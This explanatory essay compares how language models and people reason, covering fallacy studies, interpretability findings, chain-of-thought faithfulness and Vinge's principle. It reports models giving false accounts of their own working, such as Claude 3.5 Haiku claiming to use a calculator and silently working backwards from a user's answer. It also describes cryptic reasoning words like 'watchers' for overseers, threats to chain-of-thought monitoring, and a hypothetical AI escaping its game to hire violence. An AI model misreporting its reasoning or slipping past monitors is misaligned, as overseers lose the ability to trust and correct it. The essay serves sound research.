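*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines what kinds of mistakes models make and whether these change as models become more capable. It uses the erotetic theory of reasoning, which co-author Philipp Koralus helped develop. According to this theory, people reason by keeping several possible answers to a question in mind and using new information to rule some out. This is efficient, but it sometimes leads them to discard a possibility too soon.

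For example, suppose a woman is either quiet and clever, or tall and athletic, and we then learn that she is quiet. It doesn't follow that she is clever, because she could be tall, athletic and quiet without being clever. In earlier research with a similar puzzle about playing cards, 60% of people made the same kind of mistake as concluding that she is clever.

The researchers used software to generate 383 new problems on which the theory predicts people will make a mistake. They gave each problem an unfamiliar setting, such as an alchemist studying "cosmic dust" and "vital mercury", and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. The models ranged from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7. For each model, the researchers calculated the share of wrong answers that were mistakes the theory predicts people will make.

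That share tended to be higher in models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the responses people prefer. The trend was fairly weak, with a correlation of 0.36, so the ranking on one measure accounted for about 13% of the variation in the other. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 2.7% of the time. Ratings based on people's preferences might also favour models that reason in familiar ways. However, the share was also correlated with the estimated computation used in training, which doesn't depend on people's preferences. That correlation was 0.49 among the 19 models with comparable estimates.

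Models got 40.6% of these problems right on average, and their accuracy did not correlate with their rating. If stronger models make as many mistakes but a larger share are human-like, the total number of human-like mistakes should rise too. Richardson and colleagues found no significant trend in that total, which is another reason to treat the result with caution. They also compared the models with a theory of human reasoning instead of giving the 383 problems to people, so the finding depends on how accurately the theory predicts people's mistakes.

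Reversing the order of the statements does not change what logically follows from them, but it affects the conclusions people draw and often prevents this kind of mistake. It often prevented the models' mistakes too. For GPT-4.5, 68% of the human-like mistakes became correct answers when the order was reversed. This makes it less likely that the models share people's mistakes by coincidence.

### Copied mistakes

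The models could have learned these mistakes from people. Richardson and colleagues mention that stronger models may have had more training on faulty human reasoning, or that training on human feedback may have pushed models towards similar habits. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) write that models pick up some human-like biases from the text they learn from. They add that human feedback amplifies others, because the people giving it are biased themselves.

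The third cause is the network's design. Most language models process each piece of text using only what came before it, which can make them sensitive to order regardless of their training data. People may be sensitive to order because their memory and attention are limited. Models and people could therefore react similarly to reordered statements for different reasons, which weakens the extra support that the reversal test seemed to give.

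In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) apply the copying explanation to good reasoning as well as bad. Someone who finds their lawn wet may suppose that it rained, and could then check whether a sprinkler was on. Floridi and colleagues argue that a model produces similar explanations because it has learned the patterns of people's explanations from text, and that it doesn't test those explanations against reality. They regard its apparent reasoning as an illusion. Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental, and it depends on how much a system must do before its pattern completion counts as reasoning.

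The experiments rule out only the simplest kind of copying, which is memorising answers, because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a newly generated problem about cosmic dust. It could still have learned a general habit of discarding possibilities too early from many examples of people doing so. People also pick up bad habits of reasoning from one another. If the model did learn such a habit, the mistake would be a stable part of how it reasons, and someone who knew about human fallacies could predict it.

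The origin of a mistake still matters for predicting when it will stop. If people discard possibilities to save effort, they should do it less when they have more time and a good reason to be careful. A model that has only learned to imitate the mistake might keep making it however long it reasons, or it might stop as soon as developers reward correct answers on similar problems. One direct test would be to train a model on text without any examples of a particular fallacy. If the model committed the fallacy anyway, copying could not be the explanation.

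### Whether better models become more human

In 2023, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reported that as OpenAI's models developed, they began to make the quick, intuitive errors that people make, but that these errors disappeared in ChatGPT. The more recent comparison mentioned earlier also suggests that more capable models can respond less like people. In it, frontier models outscored people but matched their responses less closely than a much weaker model did.

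The conditionals study adds some indirect evidence. Several of the strongest models tested were in the strictly logical group, while small models such as Mistral-7B interpreted the lawn sentences more as people do. Morosi and colleagues did not measure capability itself, and the division was imperfect, since the "only if" group also included large models such as Kimi K2. Models designed for reasoning did about as well as the others.

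This can be consistent with Richardson and colleagues' finding that stronger models make more human-like errors, because they measured human-like errors as a share of a model's wrong answers. A model could become more logical overall and still make human-like mistakes on the problems it gets wrong. Both studies tested a version of GPT-4o, which kept to strict logic with conditionals but made some of the predicted mistakes on the generated problems. Richardson and colleagues also treat going beyond strict logic as an error, whereas Morosi and colleagues treat it as a human skill. Someone who concludes that the quiet woman is clever may partly be making a sensible guess about why her quietness was mentioned.

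In the guessing game, by contrast, larger models became more like people because people were good at it. This result and the disappearance of intuitive errors from ChatGPT both fit the argument about the actress in the bar, that a network should share people's competence more than their lapses. The 38-model study is harder to reconcile with that argument, because the lapses persisted in stronger models and made up a larger share of their errors.

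More capable models don't always start out closer to ideal reasoning than people are. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examined how models respond to nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people towards one option, such as selecting it by default. Reasoning for longer made the strongest models harder to steer, but only brought them to about the level of people, who are also sensitive to nudges. With one kind of nudge, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. The same model could therefore respond to nudges more or less as people do, depending on how much its user was willing to spend.

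This kind of comparison also becomes harder as models improve. Wang left arithmetic out of the reanalysis because every reasoning model got nearly all of it right, and the models made so few mistakes on the relational problems that those results were difficult to interpret. Researchers can look for harder problems, but if the problems are too hard for people, there will be no human pattern of success and failure to compare with the model's.

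## What models' internal processing and written reasoning show

Experiments that compare answers, mistakes and effort don't settle whether a model reaches a humanlike answer through humanlike steps. Researchers look for those steps inside the network and in the model's written chain of thought, and the two sets of findings don't always match.

### Tracing a computation

Developers can read every number in a network, but the numbers are hard to interpret, partly because a single artificial neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this by training a more readable substitute that approximately reproduces the network's activity. It has 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers label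 a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

For a given prompt, researchers draw a graph of which features activated which others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute model, they test it on the original network by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was working out the state first, as a person would, and not just repeating a memorised phrase, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips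 this step.

The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They published the successes, and even the graphs for those prompts capture only a small part of what the network does. The examples therefore show that certain steps occur in one model, but give little evidence of how common those steps are.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at the same time instead of adding the columns and carrying. One path estimates the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The network then combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

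Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers. A person could also estimate a total and then correct its last digit, but schools teach a different method, and few people would do both steps at once.

The two methods could even produce the same mistake, in which case the answer alone would not show which method was used. A child who forgets to carry the 1 will answer 85. A system that added as Haiku does, but estimated 89 instead of 92, would also answer 85, because that is the nearest number ending in 5.

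The model uses the same last-digit feature in places where a person might not notice any arithmetic. In one academic citation, it had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal began around 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Other networks also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, like a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add by turning the helix, much as turning a clock's hour hand forward eight hours from seven brings it to three. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, works out which month comes six months after August. The model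 converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February. Some people may do this too, but the model represents each of these numbers as positions on circles, and it seems to use the same mechanism for several other addition-like tasks.

### What the model says it did

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation was false, because when they checked the network's activity on this longer prompt, they found the same two parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through whatever adjustments to the network produced better answers.

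People also misreport how they reached an answer, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. In later experiments on "choice blindness", an experimenter secretly replaces the option a person chose with one they rejected, and many people then give reasons for preferring the replacement. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues connect findings like these with the addition case in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses to a later Anthropic study. They add that people can observe their own thinking accurately, but mostly when it is slow and goes one step at a time.

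The parallel with people is therefore closest for quick answers. Someone who knows immediately that 6 + 9 is 15 can't say how the answer came to mind, whereas someone who has just carried a 1 on paper usually can explain what they did. Haiku answered 36 + 59 without writing out any steps, so it was more like the person who answers immediately, but it gave the explanation a schoolchild would give, that it had carried the 1. Anyone who relied on that explanation would have thought the model's method was more human than it was.

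### A shared workspace

A model can report some of what happens inside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this using global workspace theory, a theory of the human mind. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, such as recognising faces and keeping one's balance, and people are unaware of most of this activity. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

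The researchers looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. A pattern might have this effect in one context by accident, so they averaged over a thousand prompts:

*J* = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)]

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the list of numbers that represents piece of text *t* at layer *l*, one of the network's processing stages. The fraction measures how much a small change in those numbers alters the numbers at the final layer, for the same piece of text or a later one, *t*′. E is the average over positions and prompts. The network's last operation converts the final numbers into scores for words, so *J* can translate activity at an intermediate layer into a list of words the model is disposed to say. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives like *J*.

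One test used a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared at the model's intermediate layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

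The models could also hold something in mind while doing another task. Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 as instructed, and the lens picked up "nine" and then "seven". A concept appeared more often when the researchers told models to ignore it than when they didn't mention it. People told not to think of a white bear have the same trouble.

If these patterns work like a workspace, interfering with them should affect deliberate reasoning but not routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for an author who wrote in the same language as the passage, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

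The researchers also suppressed the ten most active of these patterns at each point in the text. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model did about as well as before at judging the sentiment of a text and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Suppression also damaged its ability to translate, summarise and write sonnets. Anthropic summarises this as the loss of Claude's "higher-order cognitive functions", which is rather broad, since the model could still answer the exam questions.

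### Familiar steps made of unfamiliar ones

Arithmetic looks more human through this lens than in the graph of 36 + 59. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 came to the top of the list first, then 42, then 49. A person would normally reach the same results in the same order.

The two findings are compatible, because a model could do the operations in a human order while carrying out each addition by an unfamiliar method. Nobody has shown both in the same calculation, and the evidence comes from models released about a year apart. But together the findings suggest that whether a model uses human steps depends on how finely one divides the steps.

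The medical example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* shows a similar mixture. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, and for rival diagnoses such as gallbladder problems. It then suggested asking about a symptom that would help confirm preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, it suggested a question suited to a rival diagnosis instead. A doctor might reason similarly. In other medical cases, however, the model seemed to combine many rules of thumb, some of which made less clinical sense than others.

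### What the workspace finding leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the models have a workspace built like the brain's. In the theory, separate specialised processes compete to enter the workspace, and loops of activity keep information there. A standard language model has no obvious equivalent of these processes, and information passes through its layers once for each piece of text, without looping back. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single piece of text, so it may miss others.

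The functions that models and people share still differ in their details. People can hold only three or four items in working memory. The lens typically finds about 25 active words at a time, but many are aspects of the same thing, and Dehaene and colleagues put the number of coherent ideas at around six. A model can also access its internal representations of anything earlier in the conversation, whereas a person's memory of a moment ago has already begun to fade. As far as the lens can detect, the model's workspace contains only words and parts of words, while people also think in images and planned movements.

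The researchers take no position on whether any of this involves experience. They found that suppressing the workspace made models use flatter, more mechanical language to describe both their own experience and another person's feelings. Because both descriptions changed, the result is evidence about how models write about experience, and gives little reason to think they have it.

Anthropic studied its own models and invited the commentaries, so outside checks matter. One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from another company. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, but doesn't judge whether this resembles a global workspace. Researchers at Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, consider the case for a workspace significant but inconclusive.

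### When the chain of thought leaves out the reason

Many users can read some of a model's written reasoning, though few can inspect the network's internal activity. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning sometimes matched its internal processing and sometimes did not. When the model wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, a graph of its internal processing showed it taking the square root of 64, as the text implied. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The model appeared to be guessing, though the method might have missed a calculation.

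In a third version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Whenever the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its working to reach it. This behaviour is recognisably human, since a student who has looked up the answer in the back of the book might do the same. But the model's written reasoning did not show that it was working backwards from the user's answer.

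Tests on larger samples usually give a model a question with a hint, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, reports such tests and concludes that the chain of thought doesn't always mention a hint that changed the answer.

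*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints influenced 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer to the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither, and in 0.5%, only in the answer. Overall, models acknowledged the hint in about 88% of chains of thought and about 33% of answers, though the rates varied widely between models and types of hint.

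In these figures, models appear much more candid in the chain of thought than in the answer. But a model can mention a hint and still give other reasons for agreeing with it, so the text may fully explain the answer in a smaller share of cases. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses a related difficulty. A single sentence in a chain of thought tends to make an outcome more or less likely without determining it, and the reason a model states often fits several incompatible explanations of what it was doing.

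*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined illogical shortcuts, in which a model makes an unjustified step without disclosing it. The researchers showed models their own reasoning in a separate conversation to test whether they could recognise these shortcuts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in all 13 responses with a confirmed shortcut, and the researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of such errors. However, Claude also found an illogical step in 40 of the 56 responses without a confirmed shortcut, so it may have been too quick to call steps illogical. Recognising a mistake afterwards also doesn't establish that the model noticed it at the time, since people often spot errors on rereading that they missed while writing.

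### When a model needs to write things down

A model's written reasoning is more likely to show its real steps when the model cannot solve the problem without writing them down. A standard network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete before producing the next piece of text. To complete more, it has to write intermediate results and read them back. The workspace experiments support this. Suppressing the workspace reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

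A hint, by contrast, can change a model's answer without the model mentioning it. The chain of thought should therefore be a better guide to a long calculation than to why a model preferred one of two answers it could have given immediately. Even in a long calculation, the text records the results the model needs later but may omit how it got from one to the next.

### "Marinade" and "watchers"

Some chains of thought are hard to read. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning from OpenAI models that contained ordinary English words in strange places. According to the technology news site The Decoder, "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often than in ordinary web text. Some of the odd words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" seemed connected with breaking rules. Others changed meaning from one use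 to the next or appeared in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

One explanation is that the models were developing a private shorthand, the "neuralese" that training could encourage by rewarding only results. The stable meaning of "watchers" fits this explanation, but the shifting meaning of "illusions" doesn't, because shorthand is of little use to a writer who can't rely on its meaning. Schoen reports that the odd vocabulary increased sharply as training made the models more capable, but that its meanings did not become stable. It increased even faster on a standard test of difficult science questions than on tasks designed to study whether models behave as their developers intend, which makes it less likely that the words exist mainly to hide misbehaviour.

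The words might also be a habit that training never removed because it did no harm, or they might help in some way that doesn't depend on their meaning. Schoen's best guess draws on research into how reasoning models retrieve learned facts. If writing more text helps a model retrieve a fact, a word could be useful even when it is unrelated to the problem. Researchers could test whether answers get worse when the odd words are deleted or replaced. This would help separate the explanations, though a word such as "watchers" might matter in one passage and have no effect in another.

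*The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay, notes that published excerpts of reasoning from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the same words as those from o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It suggests that the three may share a base model. If so, they are not three independent examples of reasoning drifting away from ordinary English.

Developers want to read a model's written reasoning because it can reveal when the model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor. Astra also uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text, which could reduce a model's need to write down its steps. The safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending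 the technique until people could no longer follow models' reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable enough to monitor.

### Readable reasoning as evidence of likeness

A readable chain of thought is good evidence that a model can express a problem in human concepts and put the steps in an order people can follow. If the model can't reach its answer without the text, the text is also some evidence that those steps are part of how it solves the problem. The text is much weaker evidence about the processing between written steps, or about the model's motives, since a model can leave out the hint that decided its answer.

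Unreadable reasoning is similarly weak evidence that a model thinks in an alien way. A person's private notes can be meaningless to everyone else even when the person is reasoning normally. Likewise, a model could write "marinade" in the middle of a calculation whose steps a person would recognise. Another model could describe column addition in perfect English while computing the sum by rotating a helix-shaped representation of the numbers.

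Models should also be compared with how people actually think, which people's own accounts can misrepresent. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* suggests that language models' imitation of reasoning resembles some of our own quick, intuitive thinking, and notes that many people's expectations about the world come from experience rather than careful inference. A model that reaches an answer by several rough methods and then gives a tidy explanation may be more like us than a model whose explanations always match its methods.

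Still, which account of the steps is true matters for predicting Haiku's mistakes. Someone who believed its explanation of 36 + 59 would expect mistakes when it had to carry, while the graph would lead them to expect mistakes when Haiku's estimate of the total was poor, even on sums with nothing to carry.

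## What can and cannot be predicted about a more capable agent

People can study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 because they already know the answer is 95. They only have to work out where the model will go wrong. When a system is better at a task than the people studying it, they don't know the right answer, so they can't predict what the system will do just from knowing that it is usually right.

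The best-known claim about this problem is Vinge's principle, which takes its name from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

### A story nobody could write

Vinge told the magazine Strange Horizons that the first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (*Analog*, 1966), was about amplified intelligence. He never wrote the sequel he considered important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

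Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of the letter. He thought writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own, and that once people create one, the world will "pass beyond our understanding". He called that point a singularity, a word he first used in this sense at an AI conference in 1982.

Novelists can get around part of the problem. An author can spend a month working out what a detective deduces in a minute, or choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. These methods work for characters who are faster or better informed than the author, but they don't produce ideas the author could never have had.

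Arbital is an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, the problem of building AI that pursues what people want. Its article *Vinge's Principle* extends the novelist's problem to agents in general, stating that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play.

### Deep Blue's moves and Deep Blue's aim

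Arbital's example is Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The argument runs like this:

1. Suppose a person could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. On their own turn, they could work out what Deep Blue would do in their place and make that move.
3. They would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than they do.
5. So they cannot predict its move in every position.

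It follows that anyone who writes a chess program that plays better than they do cannot foresee all its moves. The argument doesn't establish how many they will miss. Someone might correctly predict nine out of ten of Deep Blue's moves and still lose every game because of the moves they missed.

Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win, because they understood how it compared moves. They could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, we become less sure of its exact actions and surer of the result.

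Vinge concluded from this problem that the world would pass beyond our understanding. Arbital starts from the same problem but rejects the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves. It says that people deciding whether to switch on a powerful AI have to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do, and so does an AI that designs its own successor.

Deep Blue is a favourable case for prediction because its programmers wrote the procedure that made it aim at winning. Developers train a language model by rewarding some outputs and not others, without writing its aims into it directly, so it is harder to establish what the trained network will pursue. Without knowing that, people can't predict its results the way they can with Deep Blue.

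### How the result can be certain when the moves are not

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is *D* points higher than their opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With no lead, the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which over 100 games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A lead of 800 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The more the stronger player's lead grows, the more certain the result becomes.

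Individual moves remain much less certain. Chess researchers measure how often a player chooses the move that a strong engine lists first, which the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Week 3* call the move-match percentage. In the experiments with Maia, every version of Stockfish matched online players' moves less than half the time. Stronger players do not necessarily match an engine more often when the positions are hard. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) gave difficult puzzles to four leading grandmasters, who chose the same move as the program AlphaZero in 0% to 38% of them. The researchers had selected these puzzles to bring out ideas that human players tend to miss, so the figures should be higher for ordinary games, which have many obvious moves.

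A chess player's own choice of move is also a reasonable forecast of the engine's. An article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, argues that a master should expect a modern program to play whatever move the master thinks is best. People could once predict a program's moves from a known weakness, such as moving its queen too much, but such descriptions stopped being useful as the programs improved.

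If a strong player can predict each of an engine's moves with 50% probability, and the predictions are independent, the chance of predicting all the engine's moves in a 40-move game is 0.5⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion. At 90% per move, it is still only about 1.5%. But if the engine is rated 800 points above the player, even someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can predict the winner with considerable confidence.

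That person would be relying on a long record of games between rated players. No comparable record exists for a new AI doing something no AI has done before. People might still expect it to succeed, but they could not calculate its chances from past results.

Marks and colleagues predict what assistants will do by treating them as characters with a psychology. Chess programs became harder to predict by a similar method as they got better at winning. They lost their recognisable quirks because nearly everything about a chess move affects the result. But an assistant can be polite or blunt and still write equally good code, so greater ability need not remove that part of its character.

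### RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to explain how someone can be unsure about every move but confident about the result.

Suppose a woman is playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves she writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. Her forecasts are well calibrated if the moves she considers 5% likely are played about 5% of the time. She can easily achieve this without knowing much about chess. If there are 20 legal moves, she can give each one 5%, and exactly one will be played.

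RandomBlue picks each move at random, using her probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue will move a certain knight, RandomBlue moves that knight 30% of the time. Her forecast in any given position is therefore the same for both opponents, but she should expect to do much better against RandomBlue.

For example, suppose that in every position she gives a total probability of 2% to moves that seem to throw away the queen, because Deep Blue occasionally finds something she has missed. Deep Blue will make such a move only when its calculations favour it, but RandomBlue will make one 2% of the time whether or not there is a good reason, so over 40 moves it has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of making at least one.

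The same surprising move should also change her expectations in opposite ways, depending on which program makes it. Deep Blue plays the available move it rates highest. If it makes a move she thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above the one she considered best. She has probably overlooked something, so she should expect the rest of the game to go worse for her than she had thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the random draw has probably produced a bad one, and she should expect to win sooner.

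Her probabilities for individual moves leave out part of what she knows about Deep Blue. She knows that a single procedure aimed at winning selects all its moves, but she can't work out everything that follows from this. If she could, she would know the best move in each position and wouldn't need to divide her probability among several. Arbital describes this limitation as a lack of logical omniscience, meaning that nobody can immediately see all the consequences of what they know.

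Her reasoning about surprises works only if Deep Blue is better than she is and is working properly. If the program had a fault, a strange move might be a blunder. With language models, people often don't know whether a surprising answer is a mistake or reflects something they missed. When Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8, it had made a mistake. Because a model can be excellent at one task and poor at the next, someone who sees it do something unexpected needs to know how good it is at that particular task.

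A surprise by itself is therefore poor evidence of superior intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, because it looks for solutions where they have trouble looking. The article suggests that most stories about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

### Where people can still predict the moves

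Vinge's principle doesn't apply to games simple enough for people to play perfectly. Even the most intelligent player imaginable can do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against someone who knows the basic strategy. People still can't always predict a perfect player's move, because different moves can lead to the same result. For example, a first move in any of the nine squares leads to a draw if both sides then play correctly. This uncertainty has nothing to do with intelligence and doesn't affect the result.

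Complicated games also contain simple positions. If a player in check has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it as reliably as a grandmaster can. If one side has just captured a queen and the other can safely recapture, most players can guess that it will. The Deep Blue argument rules out predicting every move, but someone could still predict many of them.

Greater intelligence also gives little advantage on some hard problems. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes problems where a good solution exists but nothing guides the search towards it. Guessing a long random password is an example, since a wrong guess gives no clue about how to improve the next one. People can confidently predict that a superintelligence limited to guessing would fail.

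It is hard to make sure that a superintelligence can only guess a password, because it might instead persuade the owner to reveal it. Arbital describes a hypothetical noughts and crosses program that uses its own circuits as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Such a program has many more options than the nine squares on the board. People can rely on a domain being simple only if they know that the AI can't affect anything outside it.

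Another way to predict a stronger agent is to use a machine. Deep Blue's programmers could have learned its next move by giving the same position to an identical copy. Arbital limits Vinge's principle to prediction without such help. A reader of Arbital objects that a person could also work through the program's calculations on paper, but this would take far too long to help during a game.

Running a copy works best when the copy receives the same information as the original. In chess this means little more than the position and the time on the clock. It would be much harder to give a copy the same information as an AI that reads the news, exchanges messages with thousands of people and remembers what they said. The copy could also do any harm the original could, unless its operators kept it from affecting anything. And although they could see from its output what the original was going to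 do, they might not understand why.

Developers could also train a network to imitate a stronger agent, as Maia was trained to imitate human players. Vinge's principle limits the imitator as well as its users. A network that predicted every one of Deep Blue's moves would itself play as well as Deep Blue. But an imitator that was usually right could still be useful, even to people who couldn't make the same predictions themselves.

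Statistics are easier to collect when the predictor is the stronger party. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used chess engines as a "relatively omniscient" guide to the quality of human players' moves. It described players with two numbers, their sensitivity to differences between moves and their consistency, and tested formulas that relate these to the players' ratings. This method needs engines far better than the players. People can count how often a superhuman engine wins, but without another strong engine they would have trouble telling which of its moves were mistakes.

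### An air conditioner in the 11th century

In chess, the less capable player knows all the legal moves and only has trouble deciding which is best. Outside games, people may not know what the options are.

Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't think of everything it might do. The agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it relies on facts people don't know, so that they wouldn't recognise its solution as good even if they saw it in advance.

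Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool their house. A visitor from the present might suggest running cold water from a nearby river over some of its surfaces. The householder might not have thought of this but could see why it would work. The visitor might instead show them a sketch of an air conditioner, which circulates a fluid that absorbs heat as it evaporates indoors and releases that heat outdoors after being compressed. Someone who knew none of this would have no reason to think the machine would cool anything.

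Like the cat in the laser pointer story, the householder faces a method outside their experience. But people in the 11th century had the same kind of brain as people today, and lacked only the knowledge that others built up over the following centuries. An AI that discovered important facts before people did could therefore use methods they wouldn't recognise, even if it were not as far above people as people are above cats.

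The example also gives some reason for optimism. The householder could learn how an air conditioner works, which a cat cannot. Before learning this, they could still feel the cold air from a running one. And if they knew the visitor's goal, they could predict that the house would become cool, even if they didn't know how the visitor would cool it.

They would find it much harder to say what the visitor could not do. Someone who knew only about river water might assume that no house could be colder than the river. As Arbital notes, when people don't know all the rules of a domain, they can't easily set a low upper limit on how successful an AI might be in it.

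How unpredictable a more capable agent is depends on the domain. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes arguments from Arbital on both sides. Chemists understand chemical reactions well enough to be confident that even an extremely intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold using ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. It is therefore harder to rule out what an AI could persuade someone to do than what it could do with chemicals.

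### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, goes further than Arbital and claims to prove that superintelligence is unpredictable. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. In his proof, which he repeats in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. Because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concludes that nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

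This is the Deep Blue argument applied to decisions of every kind, and it has the same limits. The proof assumes that someone can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions and derives a contradiction. So they can't predict all of them, but they might be able to predict nearly all, or the most important ones.

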